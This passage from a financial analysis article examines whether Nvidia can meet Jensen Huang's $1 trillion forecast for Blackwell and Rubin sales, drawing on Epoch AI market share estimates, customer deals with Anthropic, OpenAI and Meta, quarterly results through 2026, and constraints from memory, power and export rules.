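Asked about this, Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that "Anthropic is a unique instance and not a trend", and that both TPU and Trainium growth were "100% Anthropic". This can't be true of TPUs as a whole. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than 4 million H100-equivalents of computing power, according to Epoch AI, and much of that came from Nvidia chips. Google had nearly as much in TPUs alone, so it must have been using most of them for itself or for customers other than Anthropic. Huang's claim is more plausible if he meant recent growth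 in sales to outside companies.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, from thezvi, warns that a chief executive in Huang's position is "doubtless talking his agenda and book". That warning also applies to his explanation of how Nvidia lost Anthropic. In *Jensen Huang — “Will Nvidia’s moat persist?”* (2026), Huang said AI laboratories had needed investments of several billion dollars in exchange for promises to buy computing, and that Google and Amazon could afford this when Nvidia couldn't. By his account, Anthropic chose other chips because of the investment, not because the chips were better.

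Even if so, Anthropic developed some of the world's best models with a large share of its computing on chips that don't run CUDA. That makes it the best counterexample to his argument about Nvidia, although as the maker of Claude Code it is also the best illustration of his argument about demand.

Nvidia has since begun to compete through investments too. It invested $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds in the year to January 2026, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, and $18.6 billion in the next three months. Anthropic now runs Claude on Nvidia systems in Microsoft's cloud as well. But Anthropic has not settled on one supplier, and it has been talking to Samsung about making a custom chip, according to a headline in The Information.

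### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has contracted for chips from Nvidia's rivals. In October 2025, it announced that it would deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. That month it also announced plans to deploy 10 gigawatts of chips it was designing with Broadcom by the end of 2029. The Cerebras deal added 750 megawatts through 2028. Meta, long a major Nvidia customer, announced its own 6-gigawatt agreement with AMD in February 2026.

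OpenAI's three agreements total nearly 17 gigawatts. Nvidia reportedly earns $40 billion per gigawatt from Vera Rubin, so it would earn about $670 billion if it supplied the equipment instead. Nvidia hasn't necessarily lost that much in sales, because the figures are announced plans and OpenAI might not have bought so much from a single supplier. Most of the equipment would also arrive after 2027, when the period of Huang's forecast ends.

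The AMD deal also shows that Nvidia isn't the only chipmaker helping customers buy its chips. AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million of its shares, about a tenth of the company, as OpenAI meets targets. OpenAI therefore had a reason to sign besides the chips' performance, so the contract is weaker evidence that AMD can match Nvidia than its size suggests.

AI labs have reasons to use several suppliers even if Nvidia's chips are the best. When chips are scarce, labs can get more of them from a second supplier, and threatening to buy elsewhere can get them a lower price from Nvidia. Rivals' sales would therefore grow in a shortage, but that growth wouldn't show that Nvidia's chips were a poor choice. Chips designed for a lab's own models are a bigger threat to Nvidia, because the lab will want to keep using them after supplies improve rather than waste its investment.

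### Nvidia's share

Epoch AI's data give a rough estimate of Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing power, though they don't show how much of it is used for training or inference. By the end of 2025, companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents from the five chip designers Epoch tracks (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei). Google's TPUs accounted for about 4 million of these, so Nvidia's share was at most about 80%. If Amazon, AMD and Huawei together made up another 10–15%, Nvidia's share was 65–70%.

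These figures are uncertain. Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it has, so Epoch AI infers the number from Broadcom's earnings and press reports, while Amazon has disclosed some of its Trainium volumes. The unit is also a poor guide to inference because Epoch AI bases it on each chip's highest rated speed with 8-bit numbers, whereas decode depends mainly on how fast a chip can read its memory.

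Nvidia's share of inference could be very different from its share of all computing. Suppose Nvidia has 67% of all computing and inference makes up half of the total. Nvidia would have only 34% of inference if rivals' chips were used only for inference, and all of it if they were used only for training. The actual share must be between these figures, since Google uses its TPUs both to train its models and to serve them, but the range is too wide to support a claim that Nvidia dominates inference or has lost the market to rivals.

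The evidence on whether Nvidia is gaining or losing share is better for 2026. Its data center revenue in the quarter to October was 110% higher than a year earlier, so it would have lost share of spending only if its rivals' combined sales had grown by more than 110%. That is possible, because they started from a much lower level and had large contracts to fill.

Nvidia could lose market share and still meet its forecast. If the market tripled while Nvidia's share dropped from 70% to 50%, its sales would still more than double. Market share matters most if the market stops growing, because Nvidia could then increase its sales only by taking customers from rivals.

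### The claim of a third of the world's AI computing

In the keynote, Huang said Nvidia had been pleased to win Anthropic and Meta's new AI laboratory in 2025, and that the group represented "one third of the world's AI compute". He mentioned open models immediately afterward, and it is unclear from the transcript whether the one-third figure includes them.

A one-third share almost has to include open models. A third of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 is about 5.3 million. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had about 2.25 million. Even if Anthropic had half of the roughly 4 million held by Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI combined, it and Meta would together reach only about 4.3 million, or 27%. Open models would have to supply the other 6%, which is plausible because so many companies run them.

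However, the figure is a misleading measure of what Nvidia had gained, because Meta was already a large Nvidia customer and Anthropic still did much of its work on TPUs and Trainium. A company with a third of the world's computing can "come to Nvidia" while placing only a small part of its orders there.

Nvidia can't count on business from open models either. It warns in its quarterly filing that they could reduce demand for its products if people run them on competitors' machines. Anyone can adapt a published model to another chip, a choice that only the laboratory can make for a private model. For now, Nvidia benefits because developers tend to design open models for its chips.

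### Who buys from Nvidia

Huang said the top five hyperscalers made up 60% of Nvidia's business. Nvidia now reports a "hyperscale" category that also includes the largest consumer internet companies, so the top five's share can't be larger than the category's.

| Quarter ending | Hyperscale ($ billions) | Other data center customers ($ billions) | Hyperscale share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 17.6 | 21.5 | 45% |
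| October 2025 | about 35 | about 16 | 69% |
| January 2026 | 33.8 | 28.5 | 54% |
| April 2026 | 37.9 | 37.4 | 50% |
| July 2026 | about 43 | about 47 | 48% |
| October 2026 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 56% |

The rounded figures for October 2025 and July 2026 come from reported growth rates. By these figures, 60% was too high for the last quarter before the speech, but it matches the average of about 61% for the last two quarters. Hyperscalers' share then fell, as Huang had predicted. According to Quartr, Nvidia told analysts in March that customers other than hyperscalers would eventually exceed 60%. By October the trend had reversed.

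In the April quarter, three direct customers accounted for 21%, 17% and 16% of Nvidia's total revenue. This measure of concentration is harder to interpret because the customers could be cloud companies or manufacturers that assemble servers for many buyers. The same filing says that one "AI research and deployment company", a phrase OpenAI uses for itself, contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI's decisions about AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras could therefore affect Nvidia's sales even though it places few orders directly with Nvidia.

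The mix matters because hyperscalers are the customers best able to replace Nvidia. They have the engineers and the volume to design their own chips, an option smaller clouds rarely have. The five largest American hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Dylan Patel thinks Huang is financing neoclouds so that a few giants with their own chips don't control the market.

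So far, hyperscalers have bought their own chips in addition to Nvidia's. Nvidia's sales to them rose about 40% between the July and October quarters of 2026, while its sales to everyone else barely grew. Some of the Nvidia hardware they buy is for cloud customers who specifically ask for it. Google Cloud, which has more of its own AI chips than any other company, was among the first to receive Nvidia's Vera Rubin, according to secwatch.observer. A cloud company can move its own search engine or chatbot to a cheaper chip, but it can't do that for a customer whose software runs on Nvidia's CUDA.

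## What did the $1 trillion count, and have sales kept pace?

In the week of the speech, Huang told analysts that the $1 trillion covered Blackwell and Rubin and combined purchase orders with customers' forecasts of what they would need, according to Constellation Research. The figure includes racks that hyperscalers buy for their cloud customers, but only products that ship by the end of 2027 count. Nvidia calls the total "visibility", meaning sales it expects with high confidence.

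Huang didn't say how much of the total was orders and how much was forecasts. Customers can change a forecast more easily than an order. MarketBeat reports that Huang expected the total to grow "by definition" as Nvidia booked more business before the end of 2027, but it will grow only if new orders exceed any cuts customers make to their forecasts.

He left out Feynman (the generation after Rubin), the later Rubin Ultra, Vera CPUs sold on their own and the Groq chips. He said he wanted the figure to be comparable with his earlier forecast, made before Nvidia sold stand-alone CPUs or Groq systems. Leaving out Feynman makes little difference, because Nvidia plans it for 2028. But Rubin Ultra should arrive in 2027, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). A customer who buys Rubin Ultra instead of Rubin lowers the count without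 spending less with Nvidia.

Accounts differ on whether the $1 trillion includes networking equipment. Nellis and Cherney (2026), in *Nvidia sales opportunity for Blackwell, Rubin chips more than $1 trillion*, reported that it doesn't. Goldman Sachs understood that it does, according to LongPort's *Goldman Sachs Quick Commentary on Jensen Huang's GTC Speech*. Goldman is more likely to be right, because Huang didn't mention networking when he told analysts what the figure excluded, and a 72-GPU rack can't work as one machine without the NVLink equipment inside it. The difference is worth about a fifth of the total, judging by the quarter to April 2026, when networking brought in $15 billion of Nvidia's $75 billion in data center revenue.

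### A doubling with an extra year

Huang misdated the earlier $500 billion forecast on stage. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Downplays AI Bubble Fears as He Enlists New Partners* (2025) reported it on 28 October 2025, the day he gave it. The total had therefore doubled in less than five months, faster than his mistaken date implied. But the $1 trillion forecast runs to the end of 2027, a year beyond the $500 billion forecast, which covered 2025 and 2026.

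Constellation Research says Wall Street took the new figure as a sign of weaker growth than it had expected, and a rough calculation shows why. Nvidia's data center revenue was about $194 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended on 25 January 2026 and so nearly matches calendar 2025. If $175 billion of that came from Blackwell, the old forecast left $325 billion for 2026, a rise of 86%, and the new one added $500 billion for 2027, a rise of 54%.

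Investors who already expected more than $325 billion in 2026 had even more reason to be disappointed. If they expected $400 billion, the new forecast left $425 billion for 2027, a rise of just 6%. But the $1 trillion included only the business Nvidia could already see with 21 months to go, so it was not a complete sales forecast.

Goldman Sachs took a more favorable view, according to LongPort, and thought the figure eased worries that customers' capital spending was about to peak. The old forecast couldn't do that because it didn't cover 2027.

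### Results and restatements in 2026

Nvidia's revenue grew quickly after the speech and beat the company's forecasts by about 6% in the July quarter and 7% in the October quarter. The figures below come from its first-, second- and third-quarter announcements and its earnings calls.

| Quarter ending | Revenue ($ billions) | Data center revenue ($ billions) | Nvidia's earlier revenue forecast ($ billions) |
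|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 81.6 | 75.2 | |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | 89.0 | 91 |
| October 2026 | 115.8 | 107.6 | 108 |
| January 2027 | | | 130 |

The forecast for the January quarter has a range of plus or minus 3%. The quarter also has an extra week, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*, a summary of the November earnings call. Revenue of $130 billion would be 12% higher than in the October quarter, but only about 4% higher per week.

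In May, Kress repeated the $1 trillion forecast, saying in Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company had "full confidence" in that much Blackwell and Rubin revenue "from 2025 through calendar 2027". She didn't raise the figure, although Nvidia had taken two more months of orders since Huang said the total would, by definition, grow.

In August, Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) forecast that revenue for the whole company would grow about 70% in fiscal 2028, which runs to the end of January 2028. Neither Kress nor Huang mentioned the $1 trillion. Stacy Rasgon, the Bernstein analyst, called it the "prior outlook" and estimated that the new forecast implied roughly $200 billion more. Huang neither confirmed nor disputed the estimate, but said sales would be "a lot higher" still if supply didn't limit them.

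Analysts had expected growth of 44% for fiscal 2028, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia's shares fell slightly after the results, then rose more than 5% as the executives spoke. The same day, Fortune reported that Nvidia's support for its customers, including the guarantees, had held down the share price.

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and Kress became interim chief executive. On a call on 17 November, she raised the growth forecast for fiscal 2028 to about 75%. AlphaSense's summary of that call doesn't mention the $1 trillion either, so the last clear restatement was in May.

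Nvidia's shares had been falling for a week before the November results, then rose more than 4% in late trading, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). Revenue was well above the $109.1 billion analysts expected, and the forecast of $130 billion beat their estimate of $125.1 billion. Investors had also wondered whether Kress would drop the 70% growth forecast, so some of the rise may have been relief about the company's leadership rather than a new judgment about demand for AI.

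### Adding up three years

Three of Nvidia's fiscal years nearly match the period of the forecast. The company earned $215.9 billion in fiscal 2026, according to AllMind AI's *Nvidia CEO Huang says company sees more than $1 trillion in sales*. The last three quarters of fiscal 2027 come to $342.0 billion, including the January forecast. A deliberately low estimate leaves out the first quarter and applies the 75% growth only to those three quarters:

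215.9 + 342.0 + 1.75 × 342.0 = $1,156 billion

The first quarter adds $81.6 billion, bringing fiscal 2027 to $423.6 billion. The full calculation is:

215.9 + 423.6 + 1.75 × 423.6 = $1,381 billion

More than half of that is revenue Nvidia expects in fiscal 2028, which hasn't started. But the company can fall far short of 75% growth and still take in $1 trillion from data centers alone. If its other businesses bring in $8.2 billion in the January quarter, as they did in the October quarter, data center revenue for fiscal 2026 and 2027 will total about $587 billion. Nvidia would then need $413 billion from data centers in fiscal 2028, only 5% more than in fiscal 2027.

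Sales are already above that pace. If weekly data center sales in fiscal 2028 averaged 9% less than in the January quarter, the three-year total would still be about $1 trillion. With the 44% growth that analysts expected in August, it would be $1.15 trillion. The target is no longer very informative because Nvidia can meet it with almost no growth in the final year. This may be why the company moved to annual growth forecasts.

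### From company revenue to Blackwell and Rubin

Company revenue includes many products that Huang didn't count. The table makes rough deductions from the $1,381 billion.

| | $ billions |
|---|---|
| Company revenue, fiscal 2026 to 2028 | 1,381 |
| Sales outside data centers | −105 |
| Data center sales in January 2028 | −60 |
| Stand-alone CPUs | −60 |
| Hopper chips | −20 |
| Blackwell, Rubin, Rubin Ultra and Groq | 1,136 |

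Sales outside data centers include graphics chips for games, workstations, robots and cars. The table is based on the assumption that these sales grow as fast as the rest of the company in fiscal 2028. It also includes January 2028, which is part of fiscal 2028 but falls after the forecast period, and leaves out January 2025, which falls within it. Nvidia was much smaller in January 2025, so leaving out that month only partly offsets the extra one.

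The CPU figure is based on assumed revenue of $20 billion in fiscal 2027 and $40 billion in fiscal 2028. It may be too high, because the $20 billion could include processors sold inside the racks. Huang said in May that it was for stand-alone CPUs, but Kress called it total CPU revenue. The $20 billion for Hopper is a guess. Hopper still brought in about $2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift, and presumably more in earlier quarters. Nvidia also sold Hopper chips to China in 2026.

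The strict count excludes Rubin Ultra and Groq, so it will stay above $1 trillion unless they make up more than $136 billion of the $1,136 billion. That would be almost a quarter of 2027's sales. Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion, or about 19% of data center revenue, in its first quarter of production shipments. If Rubin Ultra arrives in the second half of 2027 and sells at a similar pace, the strict count will probably still exceed $1 trillion.

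Nvidia's sales probably won't reach $1 trillion if networking is excluded. If networking makes up a fifth of the $1,136 billion, the rest is about $909 billion. Nvidia could then meet the forecast as Goldman understood it but miss it as Nellis and Cherney described it. Rasgon evidently included networking, because his extra $200 billion is close to what the August forecast gives for total data center revenue. Without networking, there would have been no increase.

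### Ways to exceed the forecast

Groq systems, Vera CPU racks and storage racks could add 25% to the total, according to Rallies' *Nvidia Projects Data Center Sales Exceeding $1 Trillion, Potentially $1.25 Trillion*. Quartr's range is 25% to 50%.

Nvidia's later statements make even 25% look high. The CPU estimates above come to only $60 billion, so Groq and storage would have to bring in another $190 billion by the end of 2027. In May, Nvidia's chief executive called the Groq racks a "niche product for some time to come" and said that such fast service makes up much less than 20% of the total market for now. Most of the extra revenue seems more likely to come from selling more Blackwell and Rubin.

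Huang expected the same. When an analyst asked in May what could come on top of the $1 trillion, he put Nvidia's growing share of the most advanced AI models first, ahead of CPUs and Groq. He had Anthropic particularly in mind, and said Nvidia had done almost no business with the company until recently. These sales would raise the Blackwell and Rubin count itself. Amazon's cloud business has since agreed to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs from the quarter ending in October 2026 to mid-2028, so some will arrive too late to count toward the $1 trillion.

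Nvidia also sees room to grow in more countries. It reported in August and again in November that revenue from "sovereign" AI, mostly through regional clouds, had more than tripled in a year. In Australia, it is working with partners to develop sites with 2 gigawatts of power by the end of 2027. At $40 billion per gigawatt, these could eventually hold about $80 billion of Nvidia's equipment, but sites that become ready in December 2027 would add little to the forecast.

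China is the largest market that could add to the Blackwell and Rubin total, but it has contributed nothing so far. The United States licensed Nvidia to sell Hopper chips there, but Huang's definition excludes them. As of May, Nvidia had earned nothing under these licenses. Sales were less than 1% of data center revenue in the July quarter and reached $2.4 billion in the October quarter, but Nvidia then stopped the shipments, according to AlphaSense. Nvidia's forecasts assume no such sales. Chinese demand would count toward the $1 trillion only if both governments allowed Nvidia to sell the newer chips.

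### What limits sales

Nvidia said in August that supply was limiting its sales. Customers' forecasts implied that revenue would double in fiscal 2028, but Nvidia expected to have only enough supply for growth of about 70%. When an analyst asked which shortage was the worst, Huang said that "our entire supply chain is challenged".

Memory was the shortage with the clearest effect on Nvidia's accounts. Rising memory prices led the company to forecast that its gross margin would fall from 75% to 71–72% in the January quarter. At 71.5%, the middle of that range, a machine that sells for $100 would cost $28.50 to make, 14% more than the $25 it costs at 75%.

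Nvidia plans to recover part of this by raising prices in the first quarter of fiscal 2028. Higher prices would help it reach the $1 trillion without delivering more computing. If the increases averaged 5%, they would account for about $33 billion of data center revenue in fiscal 2028. Revenue growth of 75% therefore doesn't mean customers will get 75% more machines, although each Rubin machine does more work than a Blackwell one.

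Packaging is another possible bottleneck. It joins the processor and its stacks of memory into one module, so Nvidia can't use a finished processor until a packaging plant has room for it. In November 2025, Huang said Nvidia had been planning for years with its packaging, memory and chip-manufacturing suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Rejects ‘AI Bubble’ After Record Q3 Results*.

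Nvidia had $390 billion in supply commitments by October. At a margin of 72.5%, the $741 billion of revenue implied for fiscal 2028 would cost about $204 billion to produce, a little over half of that amount. So the commitments look more than large enough in total. But they extend to the end of the decade, according to Kerravala, and a surplus of one component doesn't make up for a shortage of another.

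Power limits how many racks customers can use. At Nvidia's figure of $40 billion per gigawatt for Vera Rubin, about $689 billion of data center revenue in fiscal 2028 would need some 17 gigawatts of new capacity in one year. Nvidia expected neoclouds to have a total of 8 gigawatts by the end of 2026. At Blackwell's $25 billion per gigawatt, the same revenue would need about 28 gigawatts, so power limits Nvidia's sales less when it sells more expensive equipment per gigawatt.

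Even so, Huang said that customers often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead, so most of the sites that will receive racks in 2027 must already be under development. A customer who decides now to build a new site is unlikely to add much to sales before the forecast period ends.

Customers' finances could also hold back sales. Nvidia said in August that AI laboratories it supports financially would account for roughly a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. That would be more than $170 billion of data center revenue. If all of it disappeared and no one else bought the racks, the loss would exceed the $136 billion margin in the table, and Blackwell and Rubin sales would fall short of $1 trillion. This is an extreme case because other customers are waiting for racks, but it would be more plausible if lenders became cautious about all AI companies at once.

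Start-ups depend on investors for much of this spending. Nvidia reported that venture capital funds had put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026, and that about 70% of such funding is spent on computing. Nvidia said in August that the five largest hyperscalers were expected to spend almost $800 billion on capital projects in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, a rise of over 60%. To grow 75%, Nvidia would need either a larger share of that spending or faster growth among its other customers.

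Nvidia was still studying new American export controls when it gave its November forecast. A rule that took effect two days later requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). The rule could reduce sales of Blackwell and Rubin to cloud companies outside China. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can probably sell the same racks to someone else, so the rule would hurt it more if the shortage ended.

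### What a trillion dollars of sales would prove

If Nvidia reaches $1 trillion, Huang's sales forecast will have been right, but that won't necessarily show that computing is shifting from training to inference, because the total includes racks bought for training. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in August that the leading laboratories had "extraordinary demand for training and inference compute".

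Missing the target wouldn't disprove the inference argument either, because a memory shortage could be the cause. As long as Nvidia sells everything it can make, its revenue mainly reflects how much its suppliers can produce and what customers will pay.

The demand that Nvidia can't meet is harder to measure. If revenue in fiscal 2028 doubled instead of growing 75%, it would be about $106 billion higher. But during a shortage, customers have reason to ask for more than they need. A cloud company that wants 100 racks and expects to receive 70% of its request might ask for 143. Nvidia says it allocates machines based on whether a customer has the site and the money to use them, which should discourage inflated requests but can't rule them out.

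Rental prices suggest that much of the unmet demand is real, because customers who rent a chip have to pay for it. By May, the price of renting an H100 had risen 20% since the start of the year, and that of an A100, the main Ampere chip, nearly 15%. Nvidia reported in November that rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction. Huang mentioned rising prices in March but didn't give these details. The figures come from the company that sells the chips, and they don't show whether customers wanted the chips for training or inference.

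Token use is more relevant to the inference argument. Nvidia said in November that weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, was 35 times higher than a year before and 3.5 times higher than three months before. Agents accounted for about 80% of the tokens. Nvidia also said that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May, so a dollar bought about 2.5 times as many. If that price fall applied to OpenRouter, and use there didn't decline between May and August, spending there rose by at least 40% from May to November.

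In that case, cheaper tokens would be raising total spending, as Huang predicted. But OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and its users can switch models easily, so they may respond more strongly to low prices than a company with a long contract. The token count may also include stored text that agents reread.

Anthropic's revenue is better evidence that people pay for inference. Nvidia cited a reported run-rate of $81 billion at the end of October. On the assumptions in the earlier table, the run-rate was between $39 billion and $59 billion at the end of June, so it must have risen by about $1.3 billion to $2.4 billion a week. In March, Huang described increases of $1 billion or $2 billion a week, and Anthropic's increase alone is close to that. This growth doesn't show that Anthropic used more chips for inference than for training. Its accounts for the first half of the year are more informative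 on that question.

Huang's explanation also became more modest. In March, he said the computing needed for the work had increased 10,000-fold. On the August call, he said an agent needs "probably 15 to 100 times" as much computing as a person using a language model. Nvidia raised its sales outlook on the same call.
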